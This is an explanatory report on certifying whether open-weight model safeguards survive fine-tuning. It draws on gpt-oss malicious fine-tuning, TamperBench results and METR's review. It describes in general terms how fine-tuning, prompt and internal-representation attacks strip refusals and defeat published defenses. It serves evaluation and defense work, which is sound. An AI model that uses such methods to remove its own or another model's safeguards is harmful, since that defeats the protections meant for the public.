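# Who could certify that open-weight model safeguards survive fine-tuning

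## What would a certificate of fine-tuning resistance say?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that hold what the model learned in training. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a paid interface. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) avoids that name for most of them because their developers publish neither the training data nor the process that produced the model.

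Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help growing a pathogen. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning, and this can undo the refusals. A certificate of fine-tuning resistance would be a signed statement, from a body other than the developer, that a model met a stated requirement, in this case that its safeguards survive fine-tuning. The field is some way from having one. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found no standard procedure even for the tests a certificate would rely on. They knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported attacking it by fine-tuning before release.

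### Why the safeguards come off

Developers of closed models rely heavily on software around the model, such as filters that screen questions and answers, and on closing the accounts of people who misuse it. Neither works once a model has been downloaded, because someone running a private copy can leave out the filters and needs no account. For an open-weight model, "safeguard" therefore means only something the developer built into the weights, usually trained refusals. Some developers also try to remove dangerous knowledge, either by training the finished model to forget it ("unlearning") or by filtering the training data so that the model never learns it.

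Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in small steps until its answers resemble a set of new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its discharge letters. An attacker uses the same process with examples in which the model complies with requests it was trained to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation from Jain and colleagues (2023) of why this takes so little effort: fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and leave those abilities in place. If refusal training is such a wrapper, the attacker only has to get the model to stop refusing, without teaching it any biology.

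Researchers have tried to make safeguards survive fine-tuning, with poor results so far. Casper and colleagues report that papers proposing a defense often describe resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while under other teams' attacks the best defenses last several hundred training steps. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one step can take in several examples. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that weakness in both *TAR*, which rehearses the attack during training, and *SEAM*, which is meant to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can only make removing them more work. If they are right, no one could honestly issue an unconditional certificate.

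The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that filtering training data can be over ten times more effective at resisting adversarial fine-tuning than adding defenses after training. That figure comes from the institute's own joint research with O'Brien and colleagues. But OpenAI reduced the biology data used to train gpt-oss and saw no clear effect on the model's biology scores, so the details of the filtering probably matter a good deal.

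Safeguards can also fail without an attacker. *TamperBench* (2026), a suite of attacks for testing models, cites several studies in which harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's refusals, so the hospital could cause this by accident.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises an objection to singling out open weights. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models, which have the same weakness, and researchers removed the refusals from one such model for less than $0.20. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data, watch for misuse and shut the service down. It can't do any of this when the weights are on someone else's computer.

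### Two different claims

A certifier could sign either of two claims. The first, a durability claim, is that a safeguard still works after tampering up to a stated attack budget. Tampering, which includes fine-tuning, is any deliberate change to a model or its internal workings meant to defeat its safeguards. The attack budget is the compute, data, skill and time the test allows the attacker. The second, a worst-case capability claim, is that the model stays below a danger threshold even with its safeguards removed.

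A hypothetical model, Heron, refuses 98 of 100 test requests about growing dangerous pathogens when it is released. Testers spend an afternoon and $200 fine-tuning it, after which it refuses only two, so the durability claim fails. They then spend a month training the fine-tuned model on biology to see how much it could help an attacker. It scores 35 on a laboratory troubleshooting exam, below the certifier's danger threshold of 60, so the worst-case capability claim holds even though the safeguards no longer work.

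OpenAI's gpt-oss is close to being a real Heron. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) first reduced its refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0% without harming its general abilities, so nobody could have certified that those refusals would survive an attack with that budget. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one test and trailed it on the rest. On four outside tests from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the two were about level. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025),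 OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and OpenAI released the weights.

The reverse case is a powerful model whose refusals withstand every attack within the budget. It passes on durability but fails on worst-case capability, so its safety depends on whether the attack budget was realistic. This is the harder case, and it is likely to become the common one. A developer can rely on the worst-case claim only while its model is too weak to be dangerous, and Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with and without safeguards widens as models get larger. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) is software for measuring that gap. Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, durability is the only claim left to certify, and the evidence for it is weaker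 than the evidence for worst-case capability.

When the safeguard is filtered training data, a claim that it survives fine-tuning is nearly the same as a claim about how dangerous the model can become. Removing the safeguard means teaching the model what it never learned, so one test can check both claims.

### What the certificate has to name

ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, requires a certificate to identify the certifier, the client, the date, the scope, any expiry date and the person who authorized it. The US Department of Agriculture reproduces the standard in a published checklist. Most of what matters about fine-tuning would have to go under "scope", and the standard leaves those details to whoever writes the certification scheme's rules.

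A certificate would first identify the exact weights it covers. The name "gpt-oss" would be too vague, since two models share it and Wallace and colleagues concentrated on the larger. They also tested a near-final version, which they describe as similar in capability to the released one. That is reasonable in a research paper, but a certifier would want a cryptographic fingerprint of the file that people will download.

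A certificate should be just as precise about which harms it covers. Wallace and colleagues tested biology and cybersecurity but left out AI self-improvement, a third risk OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was nowhere near dangerous there. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, explains that a buyer learns little about a coffee pot's electrical safety from a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element. Testing a model without its tools may leave a similar gap. Casper and colleagues describe a model with no knowledge of biological threats that could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer, so a certificate should specify whether the testers let the model search the web.

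The attack budget is the least familiar entry, though other industries have long used something like it. The retailer Safe and Vault Store explains that a TL-15 safe must resist tools for 15 minutes, counting only the time the tools are touching the safe. Even the "worst-case" claim for gpt-oss has an attack budget. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data and perhaps a seven-figure dollar sum for computing, but not the means to train such a model from scratch. Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made bypass tools to actors with resources comparable to a developer's. A certificate could name the highest tier it covers.

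The closest precedent is probably the smartcard. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, has testers score an attack by elapsed time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the device and access to it. They score working out the attack separately from repeating it on another card, then add the two scores. But if the first attack exposes a master key common to all the cards, the repeat normally earns no points, because the next attacker already has the key. A model stripped of its safeguards is much like a master key because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The comparison with safes doesn't hold here, since cracking one safe doesn't open all the others. The attack budget on a certificate should therefore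 be the resources needed for the first successful attack.

The certificate would also state a pass mark. For a durability claim, this might be the share of harmful requests the model still refuses after the attack, or its score on a test of dangerous knowledge. For a worst-case capability claim, it is the danger threshold. OpenAI used an absolute mark, the High level, and also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The answer to that second question depends on which other models exist at the time. SecureBio's analysis, for example, left out two Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, because they came out after it was complete. The certificate therefore needs a date, and it also needs one because attacks improve. An expiry date may mean little, however, because nobody can recall the model file once it is released.

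The last item on the certificate would be the signatory. Under ISO/IEC 17065, whoever makes the certification decision must not have taken part in the evaluation, so a testing team could not certify its own work.

### Who would be signing

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the shared vocabulary of the two main international standards organizations, classifies assessors by their relation to the product. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product. A second party has a user's interest in the product, as a purchaser does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. An outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control still counts as first-party, so many hired red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) could too. ISO/IEC lists regulators among the organizations that represent users, so a government body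 that enforces an AI law might count as a second party.

The vocabulary also distinguishes three documents that people often confuse. A test report records what the testers did and measured. It is evidence, but Carnahan and Phelps stress that testing does not include any formal statement that the product meets a requirement. A certificate is a third party's formal statement that it does. If the provider makes the statement itself, it is called a declaration, or usually a self-attestation in AI policy. Accreditation is a formal finding that a testing or certifying body is competent and impartial. It shows that a laboratory can do the tests, but is not evidence about any particular model. According to ISO/IEC, none of these documents is in itself a legal guarantee.

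By these definitions, the published evidence on gpt-oss is a set of test reports plus a first-party conclusion. SecureBio helped measure the fine-tuned models, but OpenAI did the fine-tuning. Carnahan and Phelps write that self-declaration generally suits cases where a failure would have minor consequences, penalties are adequate, or someone can take bad products off the market. Published weights clearly do not meet the last condition.

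| Candidate certifier | Role | Likely party |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Tests its own model and attests to the result | First |
| A hired red team | Attacks the model before release, for a fee | First if the developer controls the work, otherwise third |
| Academic researchers | Attack published defenses and models, mostly after release | Third |
| A government AI institute | Tests models with public money and staff | Third, or second if it acts as a regulator |
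| Standards bodies and certification companies | Write the requirement and check models against it | Third |

Four measures separate these candidates: access, independence, technical capacity and who pays.

Access means what the certifier can get, and when. Talking to the model is not enough, because that doesn't show how it will behave after retraining. The UK AI Security Institute considers full-access audits, in which auditors can modify the weights, one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models. Everyone has that access after release, but by then it is too late to affect the decision to release. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 suggests that developers can allow it earlier. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, report that vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before the company published the full weights.

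ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another organization's control or authority, and distinguishes it from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. A certifier can have one without the other. For example, a professor promoting a rival defense is independent of the developer but has a stake in the result.

A certifier's technical capacity may be the hardest thing to judge from outside. When a tester fails to break a safeguard, either the safeguard is strong or the tester is a poor attacker, and the certificate would look the same in both cases. Wallace and colleagues could use OpenAI's own training system for their attacks, and few of the other candidates own anything comparable.

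The last measure, who pays, covers both the cost and the source of the money. A serious attack on a large model can cost more than a university group can afford, and a developer that pays for its own certificate can switch to another certifier if it doesn't like the result.

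## How would a certifier test whether safeguards survive fine-tuning?

No standard procedure exists, so a certifier would have to put one together. It could borrow most of it from two free software packages from 2026, which researchers built to compare models and defenses. *TamperBench* attacks a model in nine ways and keeps the worst result from each. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) instead checks a model every 100 steps during an attack.

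### Describing the attacker

The certifier would first write down its threat model, meaning what it assumes about the attacker. For Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, the certifier might assume that a professional team has the weights, public data and $50,000 to spend on computing, and wants a version of Heron that answers questions about growing pathogens and keeps at least 90% of its general ability.

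The weights are on that list because prompting alone can only set a lower limit on the worst the model could do, according to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). Tampering with the model gets closer to the worst case, but it also shows only the harmful behavior that testers manage to bring out.

The test measures general ability because an attack has to leave the model both harmful and capable, as Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Step to the Side*. A model that agrees to everything but can no longer write a coherent paragraph is useless to an attacker.

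The threat model also has to match the safeguard. The attackers in *TamperBench* try to remove refusals, while those in Dahlgren and Muhamed's work try to restore biology knowledge that a developer removed, so passing one test is weak evidence that a model would pass the other.

Finally, the certifier has to decide whether to cover one attack or many. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) measures resistance by the number of training updates an attack needs to bring the unwanted behavior back. To certify a model against one attack, the certifier has to show only that this number is at least some threshold. For a family of attacks, the threshold can be no higher than the fewest updates any attack in the family needs. If 50 attacks need 10,000 updates each and one needs 40, the highest threshold the certifier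 can use is 40.

### Choosing the attacks

Two of the nine attacks in *TamperBench* are harmless fine-tuning, included to test whether safeguards fail by accident. Six are deliberate fine-tuning attacks that differ in how much of the model they change and in what their training examples look like. The ninth interferes with the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing the weights. *TamperBench* scores the results with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that gives each answer to a harmful request a score between 0 and 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was.

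One attack did the most damage on 14 of the 21 models, but a different attack did more on the other seven. A certifier that ran only the first attack would have understated the risk for a third of the models, though often by a small amount, because the three strongest attacks averaged between 0.81 and 0.84.

Another reason to keep harmless fine-tuning in the test is that a defense may help against it but not against malicious fine-tuning. CRL, a published defense, lowered a Llama model's average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the model scored 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning with or without CRL. A certificate that covered only accidental loss of safeguards might therefore be easier to earn. It would be somewhat useful to a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records, but it would give no assurance against an attacker.

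A set of nine attacks is still incomplete. Tse and colleagues want a worst-case analysis to include pruning (deleting parts of a model), merging it with other models, compressing it, and training a second model on its outputs. Casper and colleagues found that no testing framework came close to covering all of these, and that nobody had yet studied most of them as deliberate attacks on models built to resist tampering.

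The testers should also know how the safeguard works. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 recent defenses, which their inventors had mostly tested against fixed attacks. The team found that an attacker who took the defense into account could beat every one the team evaluated.

### Searching over settings

Each fine-tuning attack has settings, such as how long the training lasts, and a safeguard can hold under one combination and fail under another. Casper and colleagues note that trying every combination would take too much computing, so the tester has to search for the ones that break the safeguard.

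For nearly every pairing of a model and an attack, the *TamperBench* team ran 40 trials, using software that chose attack settings based on the results of earlier trials. They discarded any trial in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects, fell by more than 10% of its starting value, and kept the most harmful of the rest. They didn't search settings for the attack on internal representations because each run took seven or eight times the computing resources of a fine-tuning run, so that attack's harmfulness scores may be too low.

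All 21 models failed, including the five that came with a published defense, and each had a worst-case score above 0.74. For each of seven defenses, the team then tested three of its own versions of models built by others, and none withstood the full set of attacks without losing ability.

Most of these models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the evidence is against assuming that their larger siblings behave the same way. In a preliminary check, one attack brought a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version. The gap in dangerous capability described in the previous section also widens with size across the models that *The Safety Gap Toolkit* covers, which range from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The certifier therefore has to attack the model that the developer will release, even though this multiplies the cost of every trial.

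The certifier may also have to test more than once. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release change materially.

### Repeating the runs

Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, and changing it can change the result. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a safeguard that survives one fine-tuning setup may fail after small changes, such as reshuffling the training data. In one experiment, Rosati and colleagues ran the same attack on the same model with three seeds. The model's accuracy on the hazardous biology questions it was trained on averaged 61.5%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points.

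Suppose Heron's harmfulness after the same attack is 0.15, 0.45 and 0.30 on three seeds, and the limit for passing is 0.2. A certifier that tried only the first seed would pass Heron, even though it exceeds the limit on the other two.

Those three scores average 0.30, but the certifier should report the highest, 0.45, because an attacker can repeat an attack as often as the budget allows and keep the most harmful model.

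A tester can also overestimate how harmful a fine-tuned model is. The worst of 40 results may partly reflect luck in the grading, because the model happened to do well on that set of questions. To correct for this, the tester can save that model and grade it again on new questions. Retraining it with a new seed would be a mistake, because an attacker would already have the harmful copy.

### Measuring harm and ability

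Harmfulness scores mean little without a measure of the model's ability. When *TamperBench* dropped its 10% limit, the search produced a version of Qwen3-8B that looked very harmful and would agree to help with almost anything, but its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%, so its help would be poor.

A defense can also damage a model's ability. The team downloaded a model protected by TAR, the defense that simulates attacks during training. Its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's, but even before any attack it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, against about 0.45 for the unprotected model. A certifier should therefore compare a protected model with its unprotected original as well as with itself after the attack.

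The choice of grader can decide whether a model passes. *TamperBench* reports scores from two versions of StrongREJECT, one graded by a general-purpose language model and the other by a smaller model trained for grading. The two versions mostly rank models in the same order, but their scores differ. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the unprotected Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 0.85 with the first and 0.76 with the second. If a certificate required a score below 0.8, this model would fail with the first grader and pass with the second, so a certifier has to specify the grader along with the pass mark.

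The number of questions also matters. The team measured ability on 560 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points either way for a model that scores 45%. A 10% loss for that model is 4.5 points, only slightly more than the margin. That is tolerable when comparing many models, but a certifier deciding about one model would want more questions. Four times as many would halve the margin.

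Dahlgren and Muhamed combine harm and ability into a single number. They define safety as the share of questions a model gets wrong on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, and capability as its average score on three general tests. At each checkpoint t they multiply the two:

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

They then add up the scores over the whole run, though the published totals are evidently averages over the run's length, since they fall between 0 and 1. Multiplying the ability and safety scores means that a model can't make up for lost ability with extra safety.

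One paper tested 11 models against four fine-tuning attacks. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defense against tampering, scored highest at 0.358. The TAR model scored lowest, though the paper gives its score as 0.145 in the ranking and 0.161 in the text. The TAR model averaged 0.917 on safety but only 0.144 on capability.

That safety figure looks too good. It implies that the model answered about 8% of the biology questions correctly, when guessing among the four options would give about 25%. Most likely the model had stopped giving usable answers, and a test that counts every wrong answer as safety can't distinguish this from ignorance. *TamperBench* supports this reading, since the TAR model it tested failed to choose a lettered answer in 22% of its replies to the general exam.

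The differences near the top of the ranking are too small to rely on. A Llama 3 model with a defense called LAT scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316. Changing one training setting moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, about four times that gap.

Dahlgren and Muhamed's best idea for a certifier is to check the model throughout the attack. A safeguard that lasts 400 steps is stronger than one that fails at step 50, even if both models end up equally harmful at step 500. They also found that models don't get steadily worse, and some recover for a while. An attacker can save a copy at any point, so a certifier should report the worst checkpoint and when it occurred, since an average over the run hides both.

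| | *TamperBench* | Dahlgren and Muhamed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 21, up to 8 billion parameters | 11, up to 8 billion parameters |
| Safeguard tested | Refusal of harmful requests | Lack of hazardous biology knowledge |
| Tampering | Eight kinds of fine-tuning, one attack on internal representations | Four kinds of fine-tuning |
| Settings | 40 trials for most attacks | One main set, with a small check on changing it |
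| When it measures | After each attack | Every 100 steps, up to 500 |
| Main score | Worst harmfulness with at most a 10% loss of ability | Safety times ability, averaged over the run |

### What 60 failed attacks would show

Suppose Heron's developer gives it a new safeguard. The certifier lists all the attack settings it can think of, draws 60 at random and runs them. All 60 attacks fail, and the certifier wants to express this result as a number.

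If a randomly drawn attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that 60 in a row fail is (1 − p)^60. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^60 = 0.05 gives p = 4.9%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of runs, which gives 5% here. It uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 attacks with no successes.

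The certifier can say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of attacks drawn in this way would succeed. But real attackers can choose their settings, and they need only one that works. Suppose the list has 1,000 settings and 20 of them break the safeguard. Then p is 2%, which is below the bound, and all 60 of the certifier's draws would miss 30% of the time. An attacker who can work out which 20 settings succeed, perhaps from a paper about a similar defense, will pick one of them and succeed every time. If only one of the 1,000 settings worked, the certifier's 60 draws would miss it 94% of the time.

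Even an attacker who chooses at random can exceed a 5% chance of success, because there is no limit on attempts with a private copy of a model. At 5% per attempt, 14 attempts give a better-than-even chance of at least one success.

Choosing attack settings by testing them first can raise the success rate greatly, but doesn't always. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, one randomly chosen setting got harmful answers to 4% of the test prompts, while a setting selected on a separate set of prompts succeeded on 84%. For a different safeguard and set of prompts, the figures were 5% and 6%.

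*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on commercial models that companies host themselves, using prompts rather than fine-tuning as attacks. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks worked reliably in at least one dangerous field, compared with 385 of 500 that experts assembled from the same parts. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. The models and fields that did badly against random attacks also did badly against the experts, so random testing was a good way to rank models, but it greatly underestimated how often a competent attacker would succeed.

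A certifier could replace the random draws with a directed search, as *TamperBench* does, and add experts who know the defense. This would be a much better test, but the rule of three would no longer apply, because it assumes that attacks are drawn independently from one fixed list, and in a search each attack depends on earlier results. Random draws give a precise number, but only for an attacker who chooses blindly. The realistic test is worth more for a certificate, though the certifier would have to describe its result in words. The wording could follow Timm and colleagues. Where they found no working attack, they gave a minimum cost for an attacker who follows their method and noted that the true cost could be any amount higher. A certifier would have to add that someone with a better method might succeed at a lower cost.

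### Beyond the tested budget

A pass shows only that safeguards survive attacks with up to as much training and harmful data as the certifier tested, and attackers can use more. *TamperBench* tuned a defense called Booster against a weakened attack that used a short training run and very little harmful data, and the protected Qwen3-8B scored only 0.07 for harmfulness after that attack. After the full-strength attack, every defense tested in this experiment scored 0.82 or higher.

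It also matters how the certifier measures the attack budget. Researchers use training steps, amount of text, compute or effort. Casper and colleagues warn that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A certificate that gave the budget in steps would therefore sound far more reassuring than one that gave it in dollars.

The certifier could keep attacking until the safeguard fails and publish the point of failure, rather than stop at a fixed budget. Engineers do this when they load a beam until it breaks. The result is weaker for software, because a better attack may break the safeguard sooner. The published point is therefore only an upper limit on the budget an attacker needs, and no number of failed attacks can prove that a smaller budget wouldn't be enough.

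Rosati and colleagues retested the models from O'Brien and colleagues' work on filtering training data, the most promising safeguard so far. After the same short attack, the filtered model scored 45% on hazardous biology questions it hadn't trained on, and the unfiltered model scored 60%. They then applied a preparation step that took little compute and left the filtered model's answers unchanged. When they repeated the attack, the filtered model scored 54%, closing more than half the gap. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance. That seems too strong for three seeds and a few hundred training updates, since the original claim was about attacks of thousands of steps. But the result still shows that a certifier shouldn't measure the gap with only one version of an attack.

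For now, the certifier has to attack the model and check whether its safeguards hold. A mathematical proof would spare the certifier from having to guess what attackers might do. One approach is to prove that the weights contain no information about the harmful subject, but Rosati and colleagues show that this wouldn't guarantee the safeguards survive. Two models can give identical answers to every question and still learn at very different speeds, and they construct an example that contains no information about the harmful task but recovers it in a single training step. Another approach tries to shape the model so that harmful training makes slow progress. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) shows that the property earlier work relied on doesn't by itself make progress slow, and the paper's own improved guarantee assumes a simpler mathematical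 setting than a real language model.

### Tampering without training

Fine-tuning tests leave out attackers who never fine-tune. Two papers at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, tested safeguards against tampering that needs no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers three models, including one whose makers built safety into its early training and one with a safeguard meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Some of the attacks worked through the models' input text and others through their internal representations. Both kinds substantially raised the rate of harmful answers and took much less compute than fine-tuning.

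*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that attack success rates against protected models rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, depending on the defense and the set of prompts. Its experiments largely match those in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. TAR held up best, which may reflect its damaged abilities as much as its safety.

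The likely reason is that these defenses protect only the thin wrapper of refusals described in the previous section. Someone who can get around the refusals doesn't need to train them away. A model that never learned the dangerous material should be less vulnerable to such workarounds, though an attacker could still supply the material, for example from a textbook.

A certificate that covers only fine-tuning is too narrow. Suppose Heron withstands $50,000 of fine-tuning but fails against a $5 prompt attack. A certificate of fine-tuning resistance up to $50,000 would be accurate, but most readers would take it to mean that removing Heron's safeguards costs $50,000. They need to know the cost of the cheapest attack of any kind, which is $5. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing prompts, internal representations and weights before release, and a certificate could list a result for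 each. The certifier should run the cheap attacks first, because any attacker can afford them and a model that fails them doesn't need the more expensive fine-tuning tests.

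## What do a developer's own tests prove?

Before release, only the developer can run the tests in the previous section without anyone's permission. It holds the weights, so it can attack the model while there is still time to fix it or cancel the release. It also has a training system built for models of that size and staff who know how to use it.

A developer also has information, models and test questions that outsiders don't. Wallace and colleagues could check whether cutting back the biology training data had made gpt-oss worse at biology by comparing it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on about twice as much of that data. They had unpublished OpenAI exam questions and, for comparison, a version of the closed o3 model that doesn't refuse. Self-testing also limits how many people handle the maliciously fine-tuned models, which are dangerous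 in themselves. OpenAI kept its copies private.

The drawback is that the developer wants to release the model. In a test of worst-case capability, a weak attack produces the low score the developer hopes for. Suppose Heron's developer attacks the model, gets 35 on the laboratory exam and reports that Heron is safely below the threshold of 60. A better team might have reached 65, but the developer would report the same score whether 35 was the model's limit or the staff gave up early.

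### How OpenAI attacked gpt-oss

OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on August 5, 2025. Developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often their models refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues objected that refusal rates describe only the released version, which a determined attacker will modify. OpenAI therefore acted as the well-funded attacker described in the first section.

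Once the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, no longer refused, the team worked on its abilities. For biology, they trained it on public and private data to search the web while it worked. Early experiments showed it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they built extra training data for that skill.

OpenAI then compared the model with biologists on four tests. All the biologists had doctorates and at least a year of laboratory experience.

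| Test | Skill | Expert mark | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 63% or 80%, depending on the method | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below |

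OpenAI's conclusion depended heavily on the comparison with o3, and that comparison is only as good as OpenAI's own earlier judgment that o3 was below the High threshold. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes o3 as close to that threshold. The model had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA. By the time of the gpt-oss release, OpenAI was treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

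The two published accounts also differ slightly. Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model ahead of o3 on only one test, Tacit Knowledge, but OpenAI's model card puts o3 ahead on it. Wallace and colleagues warn that the two sets of numbers aren't exactly comparable, because the model card covers the released version of gpt-oss. A one-point difference hardly matters anyway when some of these tests have margins of error of several points.

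OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models to judge whether it would add much to what attackers could already download. The fine-tuned model was generally the best at biology, though often by small margins. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1. In OpenAI's own comparisons, the newer Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking performed close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

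The comparison is cautious because OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models, so it probably understated what they could do and overstated how much gpt-oss adds. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the reasoning. If every developer releases a model slightly better than the last, open models can become dangerous without any single release making a clear difference.

In cybersecurity, fine-tuning achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on puzzles from hacking competitions and tested it on professional-level puzzles held back from training. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and remained about three points below o3's. None of the other methods they tried raised the puzzle scores by more than four points. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack unaided.

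They attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble using tools, rather than to a lack of hacking knowledge. Developers have since reduced those weaknesses, so the result is weak evidence about newer models. The French company Mistral says that its open-weight model Mistral Large 4, introduced in October 2026, solves 93% of Cybench, the set of hacking exercises that Wallace and colleagues used to decide when to stop training.

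OpenAI's attack was probably weaker than the worst case. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons, including small training sets and simple tools. They also did not try to teach the model the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. This may be the most important gap for a certifier, because relearning that material is the obvious way to defeat a filtering safeguard.

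### Which claim the tests support

The study is evidence for a worst-case capability claim but not for a durability claim, since the refusals did not survive.

 

A durability test would measure the minimum an attacker needs to spend, which an attack with a seven-figure budget can't show. The reviewers asked OpenAI to state its assumptions about attackers with few resources. OpenAI did so but postponed estimating what an attack would cost.

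Testing only the larger model makes sense for a worst-case claim because it is more capable. But the smaller gpt-oss-20b matters at least as much for a durability claim. It can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, so many more people could tamper with it.

The study is fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss-120b was below OpenAI's own danger level in August 2025. OpenAI used its best training methods, reported the tests on which the model beat experts and listed ways a better attack might have succeeded. But the reader has to trust OpenAI's account of how hard it tried and its choice of where to set the danger level.

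### What METR could check

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to comment on its plans before the release. METR notes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls this kind of work a methodology review, in which outsiders judge a developer's testing methods without running the tests themselves.

METR first received an early draft of the paper with preliminary results from o4-mini, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. The reviewers then questioned the authors for an hour. OpenAI took the reviewers' advice into account when it ran the gpt-oss experiments, so METR could influence the attack, but it gave its advice without having seen how gpt-oss behaved after the attack.

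OpenAI also decided what the reviewers could recommend. A recommendation had to improve the attack or the tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be something OpenAI could do within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, or consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that, perhaps without intending any harm, retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights for anyone to download.

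METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Some of them clearly improved the study. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, the test that o3 had not passed. An earlier version had overestimated what models could do, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also added TroubleshootingBench, whose questions come from procedures that are not online. The fine-tuned gpt-oss fell short of the experts on this test too, so OpenAI's conclusion depended less on ProtocolQA.

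METR also wanted OpenAI to distinguish refusals from lack of ability. The released gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version outscored the experts. Someone who saw only the zero might have concluded that the model had no knowledge of the subject.

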